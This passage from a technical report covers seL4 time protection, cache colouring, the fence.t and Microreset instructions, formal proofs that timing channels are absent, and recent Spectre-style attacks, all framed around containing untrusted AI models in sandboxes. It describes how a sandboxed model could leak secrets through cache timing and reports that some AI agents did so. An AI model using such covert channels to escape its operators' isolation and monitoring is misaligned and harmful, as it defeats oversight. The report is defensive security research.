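| Second-level cache | 50.5 (3.7) | 1.4 (1.4) |

Two channels stayed open on Intel. The instruction-cache leak is tiny and probably comes from the imperfect software flush. The second-level cache leak is more serious. At 500 observations per second, it would carry about 25 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in roughly 10 seconds.

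Ge and colleagues attribute the second leak mostly to the prefetcher, a part of the processor that predicts which data a program will need and fetches it early. The prefetcher stores a record of past activity, which the kernel had no way to clear. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above the 4.1 that could occur by chance. Emptying the whole cache hierarchy as well closed the channel, but increased the time for each switch from 30 to 271 microseconds, before any padding.

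The Arm results look better, but some are weak evidence. Where chance could explain an apparent leak of more than 50 millibits, a real leak of a few millibits might easily have gone unnoticed. Sison also reports that Ge, in a later doctoral thesis covering two Arm platforms, found parts of the core that the kernel could neither flush nor turn off, so it could not close some channels on Arm either.

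The protection had little effect on speed. Ge and colleagues ran Splash-2, a set of scientific computing benchmarks, with half of the cache's colours. Most programs slowed down by less than 1% on Arm and less than 2% on Intel, and the worst case on Arm was 6.5%. They then ran four of the programs with full protection and 10-millisecond slices, alongside an attacker that kept probing the caches. Performance ranged from 5.5% slower to 5.8% faster than without protection. Some programs got faster because the attacker could no longer evict their data.

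Passing a message between programs took up to 15% longer on Arm and up to about 1% longer on Intel. These figures exclude the processor time that a fixed schedule wastes when a domain is idle.

### An instruction that resets the core

Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added the missing controls to the hardware in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022). They used CVA6, an open-source core based on RISC-V, an instruction set anyone may extend. They ran it at 50 MHz on a reprogrammable chip, with an experimental, unverified version of seL4.

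The first tests used only software, on an unmodified CVA6 core. Having the kernel fill the data cache at every switch reduced the leak only from 1,629 to 1,165 millibits per observation. CVA6 uses a pseudo-random sequence to choose which data to evict, so filling the cache wasn't guaranteed to replace everything in it. It also made a switch take about 40,000 processor cycles.

Wistoff and colleagues then added an instruction called fence.t, short for "temporal fence", and built three versions of it. The basic version flushed the caches, the address-translation buffers and the branch predictors. This reduced the leak through the data cache to 10.7 millibits, but chance could account for only 1.6. Some of the remaining signal came from small, easily overlooked components, such as the pseudo-random sequence generator and the circuits that decide which memory request goes first.

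The second version cleared those parts too. It closed most channels, but a leak of 248 millibits occasionally appeared. Simulations showed that the parts didn't all reset at the same instant, so a part that still held old information could pass it to one the processor had just cleared.

The third version, Microreset, clears everything on the core except what designers list as necessary for a program to continue correctly, such as its registers. The instruction saves the program's place and writes any changed data to memory. It then waits for outstanding memory requests to finish, overwrites the caches, clears the rest of the core and resumes the program.

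This is a much safer way to design a reset. With the other two versions, designers had to find every part that could leak, the kind of complete list Lampson doubted anyone could make. With Microreset, a designer who leaves something off the list will probably break a program, which somebody is likely to notice.

Microreset reduced the measured leak to within the range expected by chance in nine of ten tests. In the tenth, on the instruction cache, the leak measured 13.5 millibits, just above that range's upper limit of 13.4, and a difference that small could easily be chance. However, the limit was as high as 163 millibits in some tests, so small leaks could again have gone undetected.

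The experiments also showed that fence.t needs padding. On the unprotected core, the length of a switch leaked about 1.3 bits per observation. Adding fence.t without padding raised this to 7.3 of a possible 8 bits, because the flush took longer when the sender had changed more data. With padding, the leak fell to 0.0014 bits, which could be due to chance.

A padded switch took 22,000 cycles, most of them spent writing changed data to memory. Wistoff and colleagues estimated the overhead at about 2.1% on a 1 GHz processor that switches domains 1,000 times per second. The overhead fell to 0.3% with a data cache that immediately passes every change to the next level, because the flush then has nothing to write back. The new circuits took up well under 1% of the core's area.

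CVA6 is a simple core that starts instructions in program order. Server processors usually run instructions out of order, as soon as their data is ready, which requires much more hidden state. Separating what a program needs from what the processor should clear can also be harder on these processors, though Wistoff and colleagues expected this to take only a reasonable effort. In 2024, the research group behind Ge and colleagues' work and its partners at ETH Zurich presented fence.t.s, a version for fast out-of-order cores.

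### Sending data in without letting any out

The time protection that Ge and colleagues built gives domains no safe way to communicate. This is a problem for an AI sandbox, which needs a one-way path, often called a data diode, to bring in tasks and documents.

A model can leak information through ordinary shared memory even if it is only allowed to read that memory. When the model reads part of a shared page, that part enters the cache. A program outside can then time its own reads of the page to find out which parts the model read. The model can therefore send a message out by choosing what to read.

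Sethu tried several solutions on Cheshire, a small research computer built around the CVA6 core. The one that worked gives each domain its own buffer, in its own colour, and copies the data across when the system switches domains. This closed the channels in his tests, but Sison puts the overhead at roughly 19–34% for each page.

An alternative is to reserve a separate colour for shared memory, but colours are scarce. A typical Arm board has only 16, and Sethu's configuration of Cheshire had four. The system also has to erase the traces of the model's reads at each switch. Cheshire's ordinary cache could not flush a single colour, so Sethu tried loading the whole shared buffer into the cache instead. But this cache evicts data at random, and the channel leaked again once the buffer outgrew its share of the cache.

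Programs also need to tell each other when data is ready. Sethu designed a notification between domains for this and found that it transmitted only the signal itself.

The group has now moved to a different last-level cache for Cheshire. The new cache's partitions can differ in size and be flushed separately, which should make shared memory practical without copying. According to Sison's slides from September 2026, the developers were still adding the padding that hides how long a flush takes. In the abstract for the same talk, Sison (2026) describes the aim as communication that is "truly one way" and lists verifying the new mechanisms as future work.

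Even a computer designed for this research had other timing channels. An appendix to Sethu's thesis describes three that already existed, through the display controller, timer drift, and the scheduler's data.

### Programs that run at the same time

Resetting the core helps only when programs take turns on it. If programs run on different cores, colouring can separate them in the last-level cache, but programs that run together on one core through hyperthreading share too much hardware for the operating system to divide. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that hyperthreading is off or that every program on a core belongs to the same domain.

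Time protection does not close the covert channel through the memory bus. The sender varies how much bandwidth it uses, and a receiver on another core measures how much is left. Heiser told IFIP WG10.4 (2020), a working group on dependable computing, that there was no effective defence on the hardware of the time. Intel had introduced a feature that limits how much memory bandwidth each core can use, but the limits are approximate, and Ge and colleagues judged them too loose to stop a covert channel. The controls that Cheshire adds are for the core and the cache, so they don't close this channel either.

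For willing senders, Ge and colleagues let only one domain run at a time. This avoids the problem but could reduce throughput far more than any of the overheads they measured. An eight-core machine that runs eight single-core sandboxes one at a time does an eighth of the work it could do. The rule is easier to accept for one model with an especially valuable secret than for thousands of routine coding tasks.

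Colouring also limits how much memory a domain can use. All colours are the same size and a page's address fixes its colour, so a domain with one of 16 colours can use only about a sixteenth of the machine's memory, as well as of the cache. An operator can give a large job several colours, but that leaves fewer for other domains. Cheshire's partitionable cache avoids much of this waste.

Time protection also covers only the timing effects of shared hardware. Wistoff and colleagues, for example, exclude covert channels that use the processor's power consumption.

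### Availability in mainstream processors

Mainstream processors offer some of the necessary controls. Intel has a feature that divides the last-level cache between programs, and Arm processors can flush their first-level caches. But in July 2026, Sison said that most modern hardware still lacked at least some of what time protection needs. The detailed tests behind that judgement date from 2019, so newer chips may provide some of what was missing.

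None of the processors in those tests had a hardware mechanism to wait until a fixed time, but padding in software worked well. They also couldn't reset all the state on the core, which is a bigger problem because the kernel can't make up for it if the manufacturer doesn't document what state exists.

The researchers want a new hardware–software contract, a precise statement of what the hardware may reveal and which controls it gives the kernel. According to their project page, a RISC-V task group is considering fence.t for the instruction set, and the company PlanV will formally verify an implementation. The work stopped when Australian funding ran out and restarted after a German agency announced new funding in January 2025. Even if RISC-V adopts the instruction, an operator who rents Intel, AMD or Arm servers won't benefit unless those manufacturers add something similar.

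## Can the absence of timing channels be proved?

Researchers have proved that a general model of an operating system with time protection has no microarchitectural timing channels. They have not yet proved this for seL4. Work on the kernel's specification is in progress, and work on its C code has just begun.

Measurements can't rule out leaks that are too small to detect, or leaks that a better receiver than the researchers built would pick up. A proof could rule out both, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

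### Proving independence instead of predicting speed

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, recall that seL4's developers at first thought it infeasible to prove that a system has no timing channels. The same instruction can take many times longer on one occasion than on another, and manufacturers don't publish enough detail for anyone to predict the difference.

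*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposed proving that the time an operation takes doesn't depend on what another domain did. This doesn't require predicting how long the operation takes. Heiser and colleagues then developed the approach.

Suppose a read takes *f*(*c*) cycles, where *c* is the part of the cache's contents that affects the read. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows *f*, but if *c* is the same in two runs, *f*(*c*) must be the same too. The proof therefore has to show that the sender can't change *c*, which is a claim about stored contents.

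With time protection, the kernel can keep *c* the same by dividing hardware between domains or flushing it at each switch. "Each domain uses only its own part of the cache" and "the kernel flushes the core at every switch" are both ordinary properties of a program, which existing methods can verify. Heiser and colleagues described this as turning timing channels into storage channels, which Murray and colleagues had already ruled out for seL4 in 2013.

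### A model with caches and a clock

Sison, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, turned the idea into a precise definition and a theorem. Their model of a computer adds three things to the usual memory and registers:

- Flushable state is everything the kernel has to clear at a switch, such as first-level caches and branch predictors.
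- Partitionable state is everything the kernel can divide between domains, such as the outer caches.
- Time is a number that goes up as the machine works.

The model is deliberately crude and doesn't distinguish a cache from a branch predictor if the kernel flushes both. For each address, it records only whether a program has affected the hardware state connected with that address. Where the details are unknown, the model makes the worst-case assumption that any information available to the running domain may end up in the flushable state.

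The running domain can observe all the flushable state, its own share of the partitionable state and the exact time. A domain waiting for its turn can observe only its own share of the partitionable state and how far the schedule has got. The proof therefore doesn't rely on denying the receiver a perfect clock.

The formal model leaves out the receiver's measurements. Anything the receiver could learn by timing its reads must already be in the state it can observe, so it is enough to prove that this state contains no secrets while the receiver runs.

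In simplified form, the property is:

if *s* ~ *t* for the scheduler, for *L*, and for whatever the running domain may send *L*, then *s*′ ~ *t*′ for *L*

As in the 2013 theorem, *L* is the observer and ~ means two states look the same to *L*. The states *s*′ and *t*′ come one step after *s* and *t*. *L*'s view now includes the caches and the clock, so if *L* is about to run, it must start at the same moment and with the same cache contents in both runs.

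### Allowing messages without allowing leaks

The 2013 property had to change because its policies are all or nothing. If domain A may send information to domain B, B may learn anything that A can observe. Once the caches are included in what A can observe, this rule would let A signal to B through them.

Sison and colleagues therefore let the policy specify which information may flow and when. For example, A's channel to B might open only while A makes an authorised call to send a message, and carry only that message's contents. In their operating-system model, these permitted channels can include memory but never microarchitectural state.

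The policy also hides A's other activity from B. If A sends messages to both B and C, B can't see the message to C or count the steps A took before sending the message to B. If the policy instead lets each domain send either everything it can observe or nothing, and every observer sees the same steps, the new property reduces to the 2013 one.

Sison and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an untrusted web browser that may reach the network only through a trusted filter. An AI model in a sandbox could take the browser's place. The system has to stop the model from signalling directly to the network software through the cache. It also has to stop covert signals between the model and the filter, even though the two are allowed to communicate, because the filter might accidentally pass such a signal on. Ruling this out completely requires a separate proof about the filter's code, for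 example that its running time doesn't depend on secrets.

### One switch between domains

Suppose a sender's time slice ends at 10,000 microseconds and the receiver runs next. In this invented example, the kernel needs at most 20 microseconds to finish handling any interrupt, 5 to flush the cache lines that its shared data uses, 30 to flush the core and 5 to change the current domain. It always waits until 10,000 + 20 + 5 + 30 + 5 = 10,060 microseconds before it starts the receiver.

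| Event | Time if the sender stays quiet | Time if the sender signals |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel begins the switch | 10,000 | 10,018 |
| The kernel has flushed the lines for its shared data | 10,002 | 10,022 |
| The kernel has flushed the core | 10,010 | 10,050 |
| The kernel has changed the current domain | 10,013 | 10,053 |
| The receiver starts | 10,060 | 10,060 |

Without the flush, the receiver would find the sender's traces in the first-level cache even with padding, because waiting doesn't clear the cache. If the kernel flushed but didn't pad, the receiver would start at 10,013 or 10,053 and could read the bit from its clock.

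In the outer caches, the kernel flushes only the lines connected with its shared data, so protection there depends on colouring instead. The receiver finds its own part of these caches as it left it, except for any lines the kernel flushed.

The kernel also has to access memory after it flushes the core, and this leaves new traces. The proof therefore requires those accesses to follow a sequence that the sender can't influence.

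Sison and colleagues proved that their model satisfies the property for every observer. The work took about 7,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL, about 2,100 of which adapt earlier theory. To apply the result to a real kernel, the kernel's developers must show that system calls reveal only what the policy allows, that the hardware has the necessary features, and that the time limits are correct.

Earlier proofs covered less. According to Sison and colleagues, one group had verified a system that empties the entire cache hierarchy at every switch, which is slow and doesn't deal with other hardware state. Another had proved "temporal isolation" for a version of the mCertiKOS kernel. That property means one domain can't disrupt another's scheduling, for example by making it miss a deadline, but it doesn't rule out timing channels.

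### Touched addresses

To apply this to seL4, researchers have to account for the kernel's own memory accesses. When an AI model makes a system call, the kernel reads and writes its own records on the model's behalf. If one of those records were in another domain's part of the cache, reading it could push out that domain's data, and the domain could notice a delay when it next used that data. The 2013 proof wouldn't rule out this leak because a read doesn't change any value in the specification.

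Buckley and colleagues use a set of touched addresses, which contains every address the kernel might access while it works for one domain. A proof can't list the accesses in order because the specification doesn't contain the exact sequence, and a processor may reorder instructions anyway. The set can be larger than necessary. For example, it can include a whole record when the kernel reads only one field.

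The proof must then establish what they call the partition subset invariant:

touched addresses ⊆ addresses in the running domain's partition

The condition applies to physical addresses, since these determine where data goes in the outer caches. If it holds, the order of the accesses doesn't matter to a waiting domain. If the set is {1, 2}, for example, the kernel might read 1 and then write 2, or read 2 five times, but no sequence of accesses to these addresses can affect another domain's part of the cache.

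This approach also avoids the refinement paradox. In 2013, Murray and colleagues removed from the specification every choice whose result a program could see. Nobody can do that for a processor whose exact behaviour the manufacturer does not specify. A limit on addresses is easier to preserve, because if the specification's set of addresses lies inside the partition and the code touches only addresses in that set, the code stays inside the partition.

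Buckley and colleagues proved that if seL4's specification obeys the invariant, switches domains correctly and satisfies a slightly stronger version of the old confidentiality property, then it remains confidential when they add caches and a clock. They put the caches and clock in a separate extension because seL4's existing proofs run to well over a million lines and rewriting them would be an enormous job.

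### The state of the seL4 proof in 2026

Even with the separate extension, the first plan broke too many of the old proofs. It had the specification record each address as the kernel accessed it, so even a read changed the specification's state. Many existing proofs rely on reads leaving that state unchanged. After the team had fixed some of the breakages, Sison counted more than 685 remaining, with an unknown number still to come at the lower levels. The C code also accesses addresses that the specification doesn't mention.

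The team has replaced this plan with one that fixes each domain's set of addresses in advance. The team now has to prove that the kernel's references to its records never point outside that set. This is a property of what the kernel stores, so the specification doesn't have to keep a log of reads.

Two student theses from November 2025 contribute to the new plan. Nair worked on the invariant for the abstract specification. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, worked on extending the result from an intermediate Haskell version of the kernel to C.

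Liang's method adds checks to the formal description of the C code. If the code tries to access a kernel record outside the running domain's partition, the check fails. The refinement proof already has to show that the C code fails only where the Haskell version does, so it now also has to show that these accesses stay inside the partition. Liang demonstrated this on a small part of the kernel, including the code that looks up a capability, and argued that it would scale to the rest. But the method assumes the corresponding facts about the Haskell version, and Liang wrote that nobody had yet proved the key invariant.

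*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reported in June that the proof across the abstract specification was in progress and that refinement would come next. The September update reports much the same status.

| Claim | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time protection closes microarchitectural timing channels in a general model of an operating system | Proved |
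| Adding caches and a clock keeps seL4's specification confidential if it meets the stated conditions | Proved |
| Memory accesses in seL4's specification stay in the right partition | In progress |
| Memory accesses in the C code stay there too | Method shown on a small part |
| One-way communication between domains leaks nothing back | Planned |

The proof for the general model is good evidence that the approach works, but weaker evidence that a proof for seL4 will succeed, because the remaining work concerns what the kernel's real code does.

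The current effort covers 64-bit RISC-V, a single core and a policy of total isolation, under which no domain may send anything to another. This policy suits two models that must not coordinate, but not a sandbox that needs a data diode. The definitions by Sison and colleagues can express such a one-way policy, but nobody has yet verified seL4 against one.

### What the theorem would still assume

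A finished proof would depend on a hardware–software contract. Its basic requirements, according to Heiser and colleagues, are that the hardware lets the kernel divide or flush microarchitectural state, that these controls work correctly, and that together they cover all the state that affects timing.

While writing the formal model, Buckley and colleagues found that they had to be more specific about what each operation's duration may depend on:

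- The time to flush the core may depend only on the state of the core.
- The time to flush an address from an outer cache may depend only on which addresses of the same colour that cache holds.
- The delay that an outer cache adds to a memory access may depend only on the addresses that compete for the same space.

None of these rules specifies how an operation must work, so a manufacturer can still redesign a cache to make it faster. But the manufacturer must state a maximum time for each flush, because the kernel needs that number for padding.

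If the number is too low, the padding fails. Suppose the core flush in the example took 45 microseconds instead of the assumed maximum of 30. The kernel would not finish the sender's noisy switch until 10,070, so the receiver would start 10 microseconds late. The proof would still be correct, but one of its assumptions would be false.

The kernel's developers also need a limit on how long an interrupt or system call can delay the switch. Sison and colleagues expect designers to measure and bound these times reliably. But a measured maximum is only the slowest case observed, and an untrusted model might well search for a slower one. Adding a safety margin reduces this risk but lengthens the wait at every switch.

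The completeness requirement is probably the easiest to violate by accident. For example, a kernel proof that relied on the basic version of fence.t would not have covered the leak through the components that fence.t's designers overlooked. Microreset makes such a mistake less likely.

Even if the hardware obeys the contract, the theorem has the same limits as time protection, so it doesn't cover programs that run at the same time. Buckley and colleagues also exclude state in memory controllers and physical effects such as heat.

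### Why a flush is easier to verify than prefetching

Ge and colleagues prefetched the kernel's shared data, reading all of it into the cache at every switch. Heiser and colleagues expected this prefetching to be the hardest part to verify. Sison reports that verifying it turned out to be infeasible without an accurate model of what determines which data every cache evicts.

Reading new data into a cache may not clear out the old data if the cache evicts at random. For example, a cache set may have two slots holding the sender's data, X and Y, which the kernel tries to replace by reading A and then B. If the cache always evicts the oldest data, the set ends up holding A and B. If it evicts at random, A may replace X, and B may then replace A. The set then holds B and Y, so the receiver may still find a trace of the sender.

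To prove that prefetching works, the researchers would need the exact eviction rule for each cache. Sison considers this intrusive to ask of a manufacturer, and a proof based on one rule might not apply to the next processor. A proof that relies on a flush instruction needs a much simpler guarantee, that the flushed part of the cache ends up in the same state whatever it held before. The manufacturer can then keep the eviction rule private and change it later.

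seL4 may not need to flush its shared data yet. Buckley and colleagues found that, with a fixed schedule, they could divide nearly all of it between domains. The kernel reads the rest, a link to the next domain in the schedule, in the same way every time. But Sison expects verified shared memory between domains to need a flush for selected parts of the outer cache, which Cheshire's new cache provides.

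### Checking a chip against the contract

A proof about the kernel's code can't establish that a chip obeys the contract, so somebody has to check the circuits separately. The contract's timing rules compare pairs of runs, so self-composition is a natural way to check them. A designer could take two copies of the core with the same register values but different cache and predictor contents, and run a padded fence.t in both. A verification tool would have to prove that both copies finish at the same time and in the same state.

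This check could also find leaky components that the designers had forgotten, because it would compare the whole core instead of relying on a list made in advance. If the proof failed, the two runs that differed would show which component still held old information.

The check would be much harder for a large out-of-order processor, and it requires the full design. CVA6's design is public, and PlanV's planned verification of fence.t could provide part of the evidence for such a core. Companies that sell server processors generally keep their designs private, so an operator would have to rely on the manufacturer's own verification or on measurements of the finished chip.

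## What do speculative-execution attacks do to a kernel proof?

Speculative-execution attacks can give an AI model a secret that a correct kernel never let it read. The kernel's proof is still valid, but the processor violates one of the proof's assumptions or reveals something the proof doesn't describe. Keeping a small secret, such as an encryption key, outside the sandbox may therefore not protect it if it is on the same machine.

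### Instructions that leave a trace

Programs often reach a branch where the next instruction depends on a value that the processor is still fetching from memory. The processor guesses which way the program will go and starts running the instructions on that path before the value arrives. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and restores the registers and memory to their earlier contents.

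When a processor discards an instruction it ran speculatively, the data that the instruction read may stay in the cache. If a secret determined which address the instruction read, a program can learn something about the secret by timing its own reads. The results that the processor's specification covers are all correct, so a proof about those results wouldn't reveal the leak.

Researchers described the first attacks of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre, in early 2018. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) uses the broader term "transient execution" because some of these attacks depend on the processor running instructions out of order rather than on a wrong guess.

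### Meltdown and Spectre

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads memory it has no permission to read. *PerSpectron* (2026) explains that the affected processors check permissions late and raise an error only when they are about to keep an instruction's results. Until then, other instructions can use the forbidden value and leave a trace of it in the cache. The program gets the error specified in the processor's manual, but it can still recover the value.

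In a Spectre attack, the attacker gets other code, such as the kernel, to leak a secret which that code has permission to read. The attacker influences the processor's guesses so that the victim briefly runs instructions it would otherwise have skipped, and these instructions leave a trace of the secret.

The two attacks affect the seL4 theorem differently. The 2013 theorem concludes that the untrusted program can't distinguish two states that differ only in a password belonging to another domain, however long it runs. To prove this for the program's own instructions, Murray and colleagues assumed that the processor's memory protection prevents those instructions from depending on memory the program isn't allowed to read. Meltdown makes this assumption false on a vulnerable processor, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

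Spectre can leak a password without breaking the rules about who may read what. The password affects which data is in the cache, and a program can work out the password by timing its reads. The theorem doesn't cover this leak because its description of what a program can observe leaves out the cache. A manufacturer can repair Meltdown by making the permission check take effect earlier, which makes the proof's old assumption true again. A proof that rules out Spectre must describe more of what programs can observe.

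Sison and colleagues added a cache and a clock to the theorem, but that covers only part of the problem. Time protection clears the core's state when it switches domains, which should stop a model from planting bad predictions for the next domain. But the kernel handles a model's system calls during the model's own turn, so any trace the kernel leaves may still be there when the model resumes, before the next flush.

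The set of touched addresses in the seL4 work comes from a specification in which the kernel never takes a wrong branch. An instruction that the processor runs speculatively and then discards could therefore read an address outside that set. Either the processor must guarantee that this won't happen, or somebody must prove it for the kernel's code.

### Sending a secret and obtaining one

A model that already holds a secret can send it through the cache with ordinary reads, as OpenAI's agents did, so it doesn't need speculation. Speculation helps a model that doesn't have the secret yet, and it works without the cooperation of the program that holds it.

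Web browsers face a similar problem because they run untrusted code in software sandboxes. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes earlier research that used a Spectre attack to steal login tokens from web applications in Firefox. A model that stole such a token would still need a way to send it out, unless the token itself gave access to one.

The operator therefore has to consider every secret on the machine, including the host's passwords and other customers' data.

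### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers and operating-system developers responded to Spectre by isolating or clearing the processor's predictors. Researchers have repeatedly found gaps in these defences.

Recent Intel processors label each prediction with a privilege level to keep an ordinary program's predictions from affecting the kernel. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) showed that the processor updates its predictor with a delay, so an ordinary program's prediction can end up with the kernel's label. The attack read arbitrary kernel memory on up-to-date Linux systems across six generations of Intel processors.

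They also got past the boundary between a virtual machine and its hypervisor, and the barrier that software uses to discard old predictions. The second result matters for time protection, which assumes that the processor's flush controls work. Intel released an update to the processor's internal code. According to Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), the update's effect on standard benchmarks was within the normal variation between runs.

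VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, lets a malicious virtual machine read the memory of the host software that runs it. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that it affects AMD Zen processors and older Intel ones, and that the researchers extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes. An AI agent that controls a whole virtual machine would start where this attacker does. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing defences can stop the attack on its processors and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. The security company Kaspersky considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines adds protection.

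Many of these defences clean or isolate the predictor slightly before the kernel uses it, and assume that nothing contaminates it in between. Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU* shows that an attacker can time an interrupt to fall in this gap, so that the kernel's own interrupt-handling code contaminates the predictor. Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions on Intel and AMD processors, and built a full attack on AMD's Zen 2. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that AMD released a patch in response. Intel told the researchers that it didn't consider a fix necessary, because practical exploitability "depends on many factors".

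Blocking interrupts during the gap would probably slow Linux too much, according to MIT News. seL4 already turns interrupts off while it handles a system call, so this attack would probably not work there.

In September 2026, researchers disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which exploits software that generates machine code while it runs. When new code replaces old code at the same address, the processor may still use a prediction it learned from the old code. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists processors from all three manufacturers as exposed. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* describes working attacks on Linux machines with Intel processors. The Linux fix clears the predictions before the kernel reuses the memory, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64508*. TechRadar says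 that this kind of fix would probably also work in browsers, but would slow the machine down.

seL4 doesn't generate code inside the kernel, so it avoids this weakness. A small kernel generally gives an attacker less code to misdirect, although that makes an attack harder rather than impossible.

RISC-V processors have the same general problem. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) assessed all the commercially available RISC-V processors that run instructions out of order and found them vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that software defences from other processors don't transfer directly. This matters for seL4's time-protection proof because the proof targets RISC-V, and a chip faster than the simple core in the fence.t experiments would do more speculative execution.

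The table shows how fast each attack read memory. The last column gives the time to read a 256-bit key at that speed, once the attacker knows where the key is.

| Attack | Processor | Rate | Time to read a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection | Intel Raptor Cove | 5.6 KiB per second | About 6 milliseconds |
| VMScape | AMD Zen and older Intel processors | 32 bytes per second | 1 second |
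| TONTOU | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | About 6 seconds |
| Branch Target Reuse | Intel Raptor Cove | 5.7 KB per second | About 6 milliseconds |
| Branch Target Reuse | Intel Lion Cove | 5.4 KB per second | About 6 milliseconds |
| Spectre on RISC-V | T-Head Xuantie C910 | 338 bytes per second | About 0.1 seconds |

Finding the secret can take much longer than reading it. VMScape took 18 minutes and read 32 bytes per second, so reading the key can't have taken most of that time. Trujillo and Yan's attack also needed 18 minutes to find the file that holds Linux's hashed passwords, and it succeeded in only five of ten attempts. An AI agent that runs for hours would have time to try again.

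Kaveh Razavi, one of the researchers who discovered Branch Privilege Injection, told SciTechDaily that the series of vulnerabilities points to fundamental flaws in the architecture and the gaps "have to be found one by one and then closed." The alternative is to specify what speculation is allowed to reveal, then prove that both the software and the processor stay within that limit.

### A program that is safe only without speculation

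Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, defined a property called speculative noninterference. A program has it if speculation reveals nothing that the program's ordinary execution doesn't already reveal. In symbols:

if Std(*s*) = Std(*t*), then Spec(*s*) = Spec(*t*), for all starting states *s* and *t*

Std(*s*) is the sequence of memory addresses and jump destinations that the program uses when it starts in state *s* and the processor doesn't speculate. Spec(*s*) also includes the addresses and destinations used by the discarded instructions. The definition assumes that an attacker sees all these addresses, so it doesn't need a model of any particular cache.

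This short program, which Guarnieri and colleagues use as their example, violates the property:

if *y* < *size* then *temp* := *temp* AND *B*[*A*[*y*] × 512]

*A* is a list with *size* entries. The program checks that the requested position *y* is inside the list, reads that entry, and uses it to choose where to read in *B*. Multiplying the entry by 512 puts the possible locations in different cache lines.

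Suppose the list has 4 entries, the attacker asks for position 10, and the memory there holds a secret that is either 3 or 7. *A* starts at address 1,000 and *B* at address 100,000. The table shows which addresses the program reads after the check.

| Execution | Secret is 3 | Secret is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without speculation | None | None |
| With a wrong guess | 1,010, then 101,536 | 1,010, then 103,584 |
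| With a wrong guess, after the repair | 1,010, then a fixed address | 1,010, then the same fixed address |

Without speculation, the check fails and the program reads neither list, so the two runs look the same. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, the second address depends on the secret.

In the last row, the Clang compiler repairs the program by adding a mask that is all zeros when *y* is inside the list and all ones when it isn't. The program uses an OR operation to combine the mask with the number that chooses a position in *B*. Zeros leave the number unchanged, while ones replace it with a fixed value that doesn't depend on the secret. The processor calculates the mask from *y* and *size* instead of guessing it, so the mask is correct even when the processor guesses the branch wrong.

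Checking this property doesn't require knowing how a real predictor works. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that it is enough to consider a predictor that gets every branch wrong, since this reveals the most. Their tool, Spectector, represents the program's inputs as symbols and uses a solver to look for two starting states that violate the definition. They tested it on 240 small programs, made by compiling 15 known Spectre examples with three compilers at different settings. It found every known leak in those examples, some new ones, and protections that the compilers had added unnecessarily.

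Speculative noninterference is a useful test of a kernel or a trusted filter, but not of the untrusted model's own code. A program that deliberately copies a secret into the cache by ordinary reads still satisfies it, because speculation adds nothing to what the program already leaks.

A kernel needs both this property and a proof about ordinary execution, showing that changing another domain's secret never changes Std. Together they imply that changing the secret never changes Spec either. The 2013 seL4 proof doesn't show that Std stays the same, because it doesn't track which addresses the kernel reads.

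The result also depends on which guesses the analysis includes. Spectector's original version covers wrong guesses about whether to take a branch, but processors also guess where a jump will go. *Triosecuris* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls those guesses can send the victim to almost any instruction in its program, including one just past the code that sets the mask. The repaired program could then leak again, even though the proof about branches was correct. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026), a later account of Spectector, also limits its claim to the speculation it models.

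### Contracts for what a processor may reveal

A processor's manual specifies the result of each instruction, but usually not what the instruction's timing may reveal. A leakage contract adds this, while the hardware–software contract for time protection covers how to divide or clear the hardware.

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a processor that takes 32 cycles to divide two numbers, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract for this processor could specify that each division reveals whether the divisor is one of those two values. A contract specifying that a division reveals only the number being divided would be false, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 takes different amounts of time.

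Running a program under a contract produces a list of everything the contract says the program reveals. A processor satisfies the contract if any two runs that start in the same microarchitectural state and have identical lists look the same to the attacker. Reineke states that if a processor satisfies the contract and changing a secret never changes a program's list, an attacker on that processor can't learn the secret from the program.

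Cryptographers had already relied on an unwritten contract of this kind. They assumed that code was safe if it didn't branch on secrets, use them to choose memory addresses, or pass them to instructions whose timing varies. Spectre showed that modern processors didn't satisfy this contract.

*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) made speculation part of the contract. Under a strict contract, a program reveals only what its ordinary execution reveals, so the hardware has to hide the effects of wrong guesses. A looser contract also lets discarded instructions reveal the addresses they access. This makes the processor easier to build, but the software needs protections such as Clang's mask.

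Their framework covers both stopping an honest program from leaking the secrets it works on and stopping a possibly malicious program from reading outside its sandbox. The second use is closer to what an AI operator needs, but as Reineke explains, it treats everything inside the sandbox as public. It could therefore stop a model from obtaining the host's password, but not from sending out a customer's records that it already had.

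### Testing chips and proving cores

Researchers can test a commercial processor against a contract without seeing its design. *Revizor* (2021) presents a tool that searches for pairs of inputs that should be indistinguishable under the contract but leave different traces on the processor. In tests on Intel processors, the tool found known vulnerabilities, including Spectre, as well as new variants, with no false positives.

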